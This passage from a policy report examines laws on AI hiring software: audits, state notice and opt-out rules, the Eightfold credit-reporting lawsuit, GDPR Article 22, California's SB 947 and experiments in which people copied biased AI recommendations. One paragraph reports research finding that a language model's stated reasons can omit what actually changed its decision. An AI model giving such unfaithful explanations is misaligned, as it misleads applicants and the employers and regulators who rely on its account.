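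Sharma and Molamohammadi want auditors to test each component of a hiring system separately and then the whole system, to catch faults that appear only when the components work together. They warn that LinkedIn and Indeed may hold applicant data that auditors need but have no duty to share it. Still, an employer can use its own records to compare everyone who applied with everyone it shortlisted. That would reveal an overall gap, though finding the cause might require the vendors' help.

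An annual audit can go out of date within weeks if the vendor updates its model or the employer raises its cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore recommend auditing at least every quarter and after important changes, and logging the version and settings used for each decision. The log would let an investigator reconstruct a rejection long after the software had changed.

Frequent audits can give unreliable results. An employer that compares selection rates for ten pairs of groups every quarter runs 40 tests a year. At the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about two false alarms a year even if the software treats everyone equally. Many employers would also receive too few applications in three months to detect a real gap. Paired tests avoid the second problem because they need no real applicants. It would make sense to repeat those tests after every update and to compare selection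 rates once enough people have applied.

Few of these reforms would show whether a score is valid. Sharma and Molamohammadi do propose tracking new employees' performance and checking whether their screening scores predicted it equally well for each group. This would at least expose a useless score, but the employer would learn nothing about the people it rejected and would have to trust its own performance reviews.

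Audit results should also have consequences. Legislators could require an employer with an impact ratio below 0.8 to prove that its tool is valid or switch to a less discriminatory one. But a fixed threshold would give companies a stronger reason to manipulate the result, and Gerchick and colleagues warn about auditors who choose the data or model that gives the most flattering figures. They suggest licensing auditors and preventing companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion. *Null Compliance* cites studies of a similar problem in environmental regulation, which found false air quality data from both companies and outside auditors. A regulator that assigned auditors to employers, and paid them from a common fund, would remove much of the incentive to please the client.

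## Requiring notice, reasons and a way to opt out

A bias audit compares groups of applicants, so a rejected applicant cannot learn from it why the employer turned her down. Several American states now require employers to tell applicants about the software they use, and some require more information after a rejection. Illinois has regulated AI analysis of video interviews since 2020. Colorado and California have broader rules that apply from 1 January 2027, and Connecticut's notice requirement starts in October 2027. Colorado and Connecticut offer no way to opt out, and California's opt-out has an exception broad enough to cover many programs that rank résumés.

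The woman who applied for a job as a payroll clerk has never been out of work, but the parser lost the end date of one job, so her record shows a two-year gap. The software scored her 71 out of 100, and the employer automatically rejects everyone below 75. With the correct date she would have scored 78, but her chances of finding this out depend on where she lives.

### Consent to video analysis in Illinois

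The Illinois law applies when an employer asks applicants to record a video interview and uses AI to analyse it. Before the interview, the employer must tell them that AI may assess their fitness for the job. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the employer must also explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it considers. It then needs the applicants' consent.

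The payroll applicant would receive none of this, because the company rejected her before the interview. At a company with a cut-off of 70, she might learn that the software assesses "communication" and "reliability". She would not learn her score, and she would have no legal right to a reason if the company then rejected her.

An employer may not use AI to evaluate someone who refuses consent, but it does not have to offer that person a different interview, so refusing may end the application. Applicants can ask the employer to delete the video within 30 days, and Hunton's *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this extends to backup copies held by other companies. Deletion protects an applicant's privacy, but it could also destroy evidence she needs to challenge the result. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm also pointed out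 that it did not define AI or provide for enforcement.

Some opponents thought the bill would make matters worse. TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports a debate in the Illinois House in which Representative Flowers argued that the bill gave employers "a way out" of including people of other nationalities. Its sponsor, Representative Andrade, replied that companies were already using the technology. Andrade had a point, since applicants would have learned even less without the bill. But when applicants need a job, their consent is poor evidence that they accept the method.

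Illinois now also has a wider notice rule. J. J. Keller's *AI workplace protections Illinois* explains that employers must tell applicants and employees when they use AI in any employment decision, which would include ranking résumés. The state's Department of Human Rights is responsible for setting when employers must give this notice and what it must contain.

### How Colorado replaced its first AI law

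Colorado passed a much more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies worried about the cost. Many in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 law would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state. The final compromise removed the general duty of reasonable care and most of the work that employers would have had to do before using a system. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments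 among the dropped provisions.

Another change matters just as much to a rejected applicant. The 2024 law would have required the employer to give her the principal reasons for the decision. The new law requires a description of the decision and the software's part in it, which the employer can provide without telling her, for example, that a gap in her employment counted against her.

### Which tools Colorado's new law covers

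The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, including decisions about employment. To qualify, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. The bill does not cover clerical uses.

Colorado's threshold is lower than New York City's. A company that avoids an audit in New York City by giving the score no more weight than its other criteria would still have to notify applicants in Colorado. Colorado's attorney general may add rules that give examples of material influence or list cases in which it is presumed.

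One exclusion covers tools that communicate with people in natural language, such as a chatbot that answers questions or makes recommendations. It applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the tool for use in an important decision, and if the tool's terms of use forbid using its output that way. A general chatbot may well qualify when an applicant uses it to ask about a job. But if a recruiter pastes 50 résumés into it and asks for a ranking, the recruiter intends to use the output in a hiring decision, so the exclusion should not apply. The employer would then have to notify applicants, but the chatbot's maker would not have to give the employer any information, because it never sold the product for hiring.

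A second exclusion could be a bigger gap. The act does not cover a tool used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for a person to review. Under a related provision, a system loses this exemption if it produces a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. But a summary can be hard to distinguish from an inference. A language model that writes "limited recent experience" at the top of the payroll applicant's file could end her chances as effectively as a score of 71. Employers might replace scores with short written summaries partly to avoid the law, and applicants would struggle to tell that they had.

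### What a rejected applicant learns in Colorado

Before the software influences the decision, the employer must clearly notify the applicant that it uses such a tool and explain how to get more information. A prominent link near the application form is enough.

Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It might say that its software scored her application and it did not consider anyone below a certain score. The employer must also explain her rights and how to request the tool's name, version and developer, along with the types and sources of the personal data it used. A truthful answer about the data could be "employment history, from your résumé", which would not tell her about the gap.

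An applicant who cannot see her parsed record has little chance of spotting a missing date. Colorado's new act entitles her to instructions for requesting her personal data and correcting factual errors. However, the state's general privacy law excludes job applicants from its rights to see and correct data, and the new act lifts that exclusion for corrections but not clearly for access. The attorney general's rules could settle this.

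Suppose she sees the record and the employer restores the date. The act does not require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", so her score of 71 can stay on file. To get a new decision, she would have to use her separate right to ask a person to reconsider, which applies only where it is commercially reasonable. If the explanation takes 30 days and the employer takes another 45 to send her data, as the general privacy law allows, she would discover the mistake two and a half months after her rejection. By then, the company would probably have hired someone else.

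Employers can also withhold trade secrets, as long as they tell the applicant they have withheld something. The vendor must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, known limitations and important updates. Both must keep records for at least three years, including version numbers where relevant. These records may be more useful than the letter, because an investigator could use them to find out which version of the software scored the applicant.

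### Enforcement in Colorado and attempts to override state laws

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. An applicant who never receives her explanation can complain but can't sue over it. She can still bring a discrimination claim under existing law, and the new act divides fault between the employer and the vendor in such cases.

If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before facing legal action. The attorney general does not have to offer this grace period to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030. Most employers that fail to send a letter for the first time will therefore probably avoid a penalty if they send it within the 60 days.

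Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week. This is a small amount for a law that also covers housing, lending, insurance and healthcare, though the law applies for only half of that year and existing staff can help. New York City's experience suggests that a department that waits for complaints will miss most employers that ignore a disclosure law.

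The attorney general must also adopt rules on the explanation, data correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The rulemaking must include written comments and at least one public hearing. Employers therefore have to prepare for the law before they know exactly what their letters must contain.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending court challenge by xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, might delay the start date.

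The federal government is a less immediate threat to state hiring rules than it first appears. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's first law and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and overriding one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the draft of the most comprehensive federal AI bill would leave states free to regulate AI in employment.

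### California's opt-out

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law, which mainly covers larger for-profit businesses. From January 2027, the state privacy agency's rules require a business to give notice before it uses software to replace, or substantially replace, a person's judgement in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. A tool can fall outside the rules if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. The company that the payroll applicant applied to is covered because its software rejected her before anyone saw her file.

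The notice must explain why the business uses the tool, how the tool works and how to opt out. This would let an applicant ask for another way to apply before a parsing mistake could harm her, whereas an explanation after a rejection would come too late. But the employer can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision, or if it relies on an exception for hiring.

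The hiring exception has three conditions. The business must use the tool solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, the tool must work for that purpose, and it must not unlawfully discriminate. An employer with a résumé ranker will usually say that it meets all three, and applicants have no practical way to check.

If taken seriously, though, the exception is stricter than anything in the other states' notice rules. An employer whose vendor has never compared scores with job performance would struggle to prove to a regulator that the tool works. Some "match scores" partly predict whether an applicant will reply to a message, so they do not solely assess ability. The exception could therefore push employers to ask vendors for evidence of validity, but only if the regulator asks employers for it.

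The opt-out is more valuable to existing employees than to applicants, because the hiring exception does not cover promotion, demotion or dismissal. An employer that lets software make those decisions has to allow an opt-out or a human appeal.

After a rejection, a Californian applicant can ask how the software processed her information and how the employer used the result. This explanation comes closer to giving a reason than Colorado's letter does, but she has to request it, and the employer normally has 45 days to answer, which it can extend to 90. She can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate data. The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce these rights, and she cannot sue over a missing notice or explanation.

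### Connecticut's notice

Connecticut's rules are part of an act that also regulates AI companions and the most powerful AI models, as Evans, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*. The act's employment provisions came into force in October 2026, but employers must notify applicants only about tools they deploy on or after 1 October 2027.

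The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use. An employer that introduced its ranker in September 2027 might argue that it never has to notify anyone. A court could instead treat each new use of the ranker as a deployment, which would better fit the purpose of informing applicants. Because the wording supports either view, employers have a reason to install their software before the notice requirement takes effect.

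Once the duty applies, the employer must give the applicant a written notice before the decision. The notice must name the product, state the decision it will be used for, list the types and sources of data it will analyse, and explain how it will assess that data. This is more specific than Colorado's first notice. If the software interacts with applicants, as an AI interviewer does, the employer must also tell them they are dealing with software, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

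The notice provisions give the payroll applicant no right to a reason, a correction or an appeal after her rejection. She would know the product's name and that it had assessed her employment history, but not that the history was wrong.

| | Before the decision | After a rejection | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video law | Notice, general explanation and request for consent | Deletion of the video on request | No enforcement provision |
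| Colorado | Notice, which can be a link | Software's role within 30 days, data correction, possible human review | Attorney general |
| California | Notice and an opt-out, with exceptions | Purpose, logic and outcome on request, data correction | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Connecticut | Written notice naming the tool and its data | No further information | Attorney general |

### Kistler v. Eightfold

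A lawsuit in California could give job applicants stronger rights under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Two applicants sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI in January 2026, arguing that its scores are consumer reports covered by the act.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Outten & Golden, alleges that the company collects large amounts of personal data, some from unknown outside sources, and uses a language model to rank applicants by their "likelihood of success". Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone read their applications. The plaintiffs say they had no notice of these reports, no access to them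 and no way to correct them.

If they are right, the payroll applicant would be much better off than under any of the state laws. Before ordering a report, the employer would need to tell her about it in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it would have to send her a copy. She could then dispute the two-year gap, and the company that compiled the report would normally have 30 days to investigate. The employer would not have to keep the job open in the meantime, but she would at least learn of the mistake before the decision was final.

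She could also sue under the act, which allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, even without proof of financial loss. For 100,000 applicants, the minimum would be $10 million, which would deter a vendor more than a letter giving it 60 days to comply.

The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, that its output is a consumer report, and that employers use it to make employment decisions. The last point is the easiest to show. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for the second gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to judging a person's qualities. A parser would probably fall outside the act, but a score for likely success looks much more like a report on someone's character.

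Eightfold's main defence concerns the first point. It moved the case to federal court in March and asked the judge to dismiss it. In a July brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company says that it sells software, not reports, and does not compile files on applicants from third parties. The law firm ZwillGen makes the related argument that applicants may already control what the software assesses if they supplied most of the data themselves. The dispute is therefore partly about facts. If Eightfold only processes résumés for employers, it resembles any other software supplier, but if it adds information from elsewhere and sells the resulting assessment, it is hard to see why applicants should have fewer rights than they do with a background check.

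The July brief is the latest step in the case, and the judge has yet to rule on the request for dismissal. At this stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so a refusal to dismiss would not mean that they had won.

The plaintiffs lost one source of support in May 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2024 guidance treating some algorithmic scores of workers as consumer reports. FindLaw describes the law as a grey area, partly because of this withdrawal. The withdrawal did not change the statute, but it gives the court less reason to defer to the plaintiffs' interpretation.

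TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, rather than courts stretching a decades-old law. The law's age is a weak objection, since Congress wrote the act to cover reports on people's personal characteristics and did not limit it to a particular technology. A better objection is that the act's accuracy rules suit facts more than predictions. An investigator can check whether the payroll applicant was out of work for two years, but nobody can check whether 71 accurately measures her likelihood of success in a job she never did. Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants might gain a right to correct the data but no right to a better score, much as in Colorado.

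### Reading a notice and refusing the software

Many applicants will never read these notices. Someone who applies for 25 jobs may see 25 links to pages about automated decisions, each written by a company's lawyers, and usually she can do nothing with the information except withdraw. A short message when she can make a choice would be more useful, such as a question on the application form about whether she wants software or a person to assess her résumé.

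Even then, opting out could harm her chances. *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants' Data, Ranks Their Candidacy* reports that the plaintiffs allege applicants cannot avoid Eightfold's assessment without compromising their applications. California forbids businesses to retaliate against people for using their privacy rights, but an employer can disadvantage them unintentionally, for example by reading the manual applications last, when there may be no interview places left.

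A regulator could look for this in the employer's records. Suppose 2,000 people apply, 40 of them opt out, and the company interviews 10% of everyone else. If the 40 had the same chance, about four should get an interview, and the chance that none of them would is only 1.5%. People who opt out may have weaker or stronger applications, so a gap would not prove unfair treatment, but it would justify a closer look. None of the four states requires employers to publish these figures.

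Employers worry that so many people will opt out that the software no longer saves time. If each résumé takes five minutes to read, 40 opt-outs would add just over three hours of reading, and 1,000 would add about 83 hours. The little evidence available suggests that large numbers of applicants are unlikely to opt out. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, most chose the AI, though they might have chosen differently if the software could also reject them.

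### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A reason helps an applicant only if it is true. A keyword score is easy to explain, but Karvonen and Marks found that a language model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its decision. An employer could pass on such an explanation in good faith and still mislead the applicant.

A better way to produce a reason is to test it. The employer can remove the two-year gap from the payroll applicant's record, run the software again and compare the scores. If the average over several runs rises from 71 to 78, the gap was enough to cause the rejection. If it stays at 71, the gap did not matter, whatever the model's written explanation was. The test costs very little for one applicant, and employers would need to do it only when someone asked. However, it may miss a combination of features that nobody thinks to change, and it works only if the employer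 still has access to the version that made the decision.

Neither Colorado nor Connecticut requires such a test. Colorado's attorney general may set standards for describing the software's role, but that power probably does not extend to requiring tested reasons, because legislators removed the duty to give principal reasons.

### The cost to business and the use to everyone else

Companies' objections to notice rules are weaker than their objections to the 2024 Colorado law. A notice and a standard letter cost little once an employer has written them, and software that rejects 1,800 people can also send each of them a letter. Trade secret exemptions protect the vendor's code. Working out which systems a company uses, and where, costs more. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* advises businesses to begin by listing every system that makes or materially influences an important decision.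 The list would also help employers understand their own software, since the ICO found that some British employers may not realise theirs makes decisions without a person involved.

The state laws also differ enough to inconvenience a company that recruits nationally. It needs one notice for Illinois, another for Connecticut and a letter for Colorado, and the laws define the tools they cover differently. A single notice that met the strictest rule on each point would solve much of this problem and give applicants in other states information that their own laws do not require.

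Disclosure does not change applicants' scores, so a ranker that marks down African American English will still do so even if every applicant receives a perfect notice. An applicant also cannot recognise disparate impact from her own letter, because disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups.

The information can still be useful to people other than the applicant. Once a notice names the product, a lawyer can find others whom the same software rejected, and a journalist or researcher can test it. Regulators can compare the employers that send notices with the vendors' customer lists. A rejected applicant in Connecticut would at least know which tool to complain about. These benefits depend on someone collecting the notices, and no state has arranged for that. Colorado could do so cheaply by requiring employers to file a copy of each notice with the attorney general. Otherwise,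 the attorney general's office would spend part of its two extra days of staff time a week finding out who uses the software.

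## Requiring a human decision

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants for a job and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The recruiter decides which of those 50 to interview, but it is harder to say who rejected the other 950. Although the employer could argue that the recruiter did, by choosing to stop at 50, the recruiter never opened their files, and the software alone determined which applicants fell below the cutoff.

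A law that requires a human decision has to define "human decision" precisely enough to settle this case. The table shows how four rules would probably apply to the 950.

| Rule | Human involvement required | Probable result for the 950 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Enough that the decision is not based solely on automated processing | Illegal unless an exception applies |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | Usually legal, but they can ask for a person to intervene |
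| California privacy rules | A reviewer who understands the output, considers other information and can change the decision | The rules on automated decisions apply |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Review on request by a trained person who does not default to the output | They can ask for a review where this is commercially reasonable |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example.

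An employer may still automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. The first exception could matter a great deal in hiring, because European data protection authorities accepted in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. Applicants would then keep only the right to have a person intervene, give their side and contest the result.

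In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly. A woman's loan application had failed after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday does about its hiring tools.

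The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender did not know how the score worked. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

This reasoning applies well to the 950 applicants, because a low rank always led to rejection. It is less certain to help someone among the top 50. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the ruling depended on the factual finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. An applicant would need the employer's records to show that its recruiters followed the scores that closely.

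Hiring software also differs from credit scoring in who controls the data. SCHUFA compiled its own scores and sold them, whereas many hiring vendors process résumés on an employer's behalf. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection. It would be odd if this arrangement gave applicants less protection, but the CJEU has not ruled on such a case.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain, California and Colorado

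Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general prohibition now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, an employer can usually let software reject applicants by itself, as long as it tells them about the decision and lets them comment, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result. Employers mostly no longer have to justify automating these decisions, so it is mostly up to applicants to complain.

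The UK Act treats a decision as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Selecting all 950 files and clicking "reject" would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The Act also requires any assessment of that involvement to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which should count against a recruiter who merely confirms a ranking.

California's privacy agency has a more concrete test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision, must analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets this test, the agency's rules on notice and opting out do not apply. Employers therefore have an incentive to claim that their recruiters meet it, and applicants cannot see whether they do.

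Under Colorado's new act, an employer keeps its duties even if a person took part in the decision. The act also gives a rejected applicant a way to ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

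The reference to primary evidence would help the payroll applicant, because a reviewer who opens her original résumé can see that the two-year gap is false. A reviewer who reads only the parsed record will probably confirm the rejection. The reviewer is also entitled to know the main factors behind the applicant's score, though the applicant is not. A vendor that uses a language model may be unable to identify those factors reliably.

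The requirement that reviewers not default to the software's output is hard to enforce. If a reviewer agrees with the software 98 times out of 100, the software may be very good or the reviewer may not be trying. The attorney general's rules could help by requiring reviewers to record what they read and how long they spent.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California has also tried to require human decisions through employment law. State Senator Jerry McNerney's first bill, SB 7, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 as the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to the law firm Ogletree, the bill would have required employers to notify applicants and employees in writing when using AI in employment decisions. But its ban on relying solely on software applied only to discipline and dismissal, so employers could still have let software alone reject applicants.

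Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that SB 7 would have stopped companies from using AI to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion and other protected characteristics.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared its author's concerns but objected that the restrictions were too broad and did not directly address misuse. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"* (2025) explains that his main example was the notice requirement, which he thought would apply even to harmless tools such as scheduling software. He also considered some uses "partially covered" by the privacy agency's forthcoming rules, though Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he did not say which.

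The objection to the notices was reasonable, but legislators could have met it by requiring notices only for software that scores or rejects people. McNerney's second bill, SB 947, left out applicants. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) describes the version he introduced as limited to decisions about current employees. The governor signed the final bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. McNerney's office had said it would be the first law of its kind in the United States.

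The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) creates three levels of duty:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.
- If it relies on the system to a lesser extent, neither the review nor the notice applies.

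If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. An employee can ask for a description of her data that the system used. The law separately forbids employers from using these systems to infer an employee's protected characteristics.

The law's weakest part is its rule on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but may also use the same data that produced the software's output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a clerk because the attendance system failed to record three of her shifts. A reviewer who checks the attendance data will find three absences and can say the data support the decision. Asking her supervisor would probably reveal the mistake, but the law does not require the reviewer to do so.

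SB 947 does not define "primarily", so employers may claim that the software was only one factor among several. The bill partly guards against this by shifting the burden of proof. Once a public authority shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, apparently a remnant of an earlier draft that covered cutting off gig workers' accounts, so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal case.

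Legislators weakened the bill in other ways as it progressed. An early version required a notice even when software only assisted a decision, entitled workers to a copy of their data from the last 12 months, and let them sue. Under the final law, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce these duties. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although the law also mentions punitive damages. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

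SB 7 proposed a notice for applicants, which SB 947 dropped. Neither bill guaranteed them a human decision, so they must rely on the privacy agency's rules, which have a broad exception for hiring. An employee who applies for a promotion is in much the same position, because SB 947 requires review only for discipline and dismissal.

There is a case for protecting employees more than applicants, because losing a job usually does more harm than failing to get one, and an employer that dismisses 20 people a year can easily review every case. But an employer knows far less about an applicant than about someone who has worked there for years, so it is less likely to notice when the software is wrong about an applicant. Leaving hiring out made the bill easier to pass and the reviews cheaper, but it also meant that the bill didn't cover most automated decisions.

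### Whether people correct biased recommendations

Human review can reduce discrimination only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the software for good reasons. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States. They came from an online research platform and were not professional recruiters, though many had some hiring experience.

Each participant read a job description and five short résumés, then had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the résumés showed similar qualifications. Two of these belonged to White men and two to men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and membership of student and cultural groups indicated race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants chose three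 of the other four men, so they had to pick more from one group than from the other.

Participants completed the first trial without AI. In the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the bias the researchers had measured in three real embedding models. The severe version recommended all candidates from one group and none from the other. After exclusions, the researchers had 1,526 trials across 16 occupations. The table gives their estimates for the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

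| AI recommendation | Recommendations favouring White men | Participants choosing more White men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups almost equally when they had no AI or neutral AI, but when the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. The effect is large enough to matter legally. If 75% of participants choose both White men and one of the two other men, and the rest do the reverse, the selection rate is 87.5% for White men and 62.5% for the others. The impact ratio is then 0.71, compared with about 0.99 without AI.

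In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". That may overstate reviewers' resistance to obvious bias, since about nine in ten participants still followed the software's preference when it recommended only White men for high-status jobs.

The software influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor. Among them, severe bias against White men in high-status jobs reduced the share choosing more White men by 44.6 percentage points. Before the hiring task, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, but none of the direct comparisons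 was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how often a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and many may have used it to break a tie. A recruiter would have more reason to object if the software rejected an obviously better applicant. But screening often involves choosing between similar applicants, and a small bias repeated across many of these decisions can produce a large disparity. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no clear difference to how people responded.

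Wilson and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. They also cite work suggesting that people are less likely to rely too heavily on AI when the task is easy. If so, human review would be more useful for finding a missing date than for choosing between two good payroll clerks.

### How recruiters use AI at work

Interviews with recruiters suggest that software can influence their decisions well before they see a recommendation. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters and managers between September and December 2025. Most felt that they controlled hiring decisions and that AI did only minor tasks. Yet they described using it to define the qualifications for a job, write interview questions and scoring guides, and summarise what candidates said.

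One recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, whom she could move to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and had given the agent its instructions. Another saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter had removed. A third put AI summaries of interviews in candidates' files and said that managers rarely went back to the transcripts.

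These people volunteered for a study of generative AI and described their own habits, so the 22 interviews cannot show how common those habits are. But the interviews reveal a gap in laws that focus on the final decision. A manager who reads an AI summary and chooses a candidate has made a human decision in the ordinary sense. If the summary left out a candidate's best answer, the manager's authority to overrule the software does not help that candidate. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence addresses this problem, but the state's act excludes some tools that only summarise information for a person.

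Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially those early in their careers, were losing skills. Someone who has never taken notes in an interview or assessed a pile of résumés may not recognise a bad summary or a strange ranking. A law can require trained reviewers, but they will need regular practice judging applications without AI to remain able to disagree with its output.

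### When review helps and what it costs

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the software, enough time to read it, and the authority to act on it. Authority is the easiest of the three to grant in a written policy, but a recruiter whose manager counts overrides as delays will soon stop overriding the software.

The order of the steps probably matters too. A recruiter could assess the application and record a decision before seeing the software's score. If the decision and the score conflicted, a second person could look at the file. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly before they saw any biased recommendations, which gives this approach some support, but the experiment did not test whether people would keep to their first judgement after seeing the AI's.

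The main drawback of requiring a human decision is the time it takes. The experiment allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé to match the pace of real screening. One British company receives 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Reading them all would take 167 hours at that speed, or 833 hours (about 21 weeks of full-time work) at five minutes each. At £25 an hour for a recruiter, the slower review would cost roughly £20,800, or £208 for each place.

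Many large employers can afford that, although they may struggle to find the staff during a short recruitment season. Reviewing everyone would also remove much of the reason to buy the software, so employers will be tempted to give each file a minute or less, which is close to the conditions in which participants copied the AI's bias. Requiring a person to approve every rejection could therefore lead to 10,000 approvals with very little review.

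Employers could use the same hours better by reviewing particular groups of applicants. Reviewing people just below the cut-off would catch cases like the payroll applicant's. Reviewing anyone who asks would catch errors that applicants can spot themselves, if the employer tells them enough to do so.

Having recruiters review a random sample of rejected applications would help find faults that no applicant can see. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1% of the people it turns down. A recruiter who reads 300 of their files without seeing the scores has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. At five minutes per file, this takes 25 hours. One disagreement would not prove that the software was wrong, since recruiters also disagree with each other, but several with the same cause would justify an investigation. Sampling does little for applicants outside the sample, so it should supplement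 a right to review.

An employer can also test the reviewers by adding fictitious applications with deliberately wrong scores, such as a strong résumé given a score of 20, and counting how many the reviewers correct. The results would give a regulator much better evidence of meaningful review than a policy document or a low override rate.

### Whether people would decide better alone

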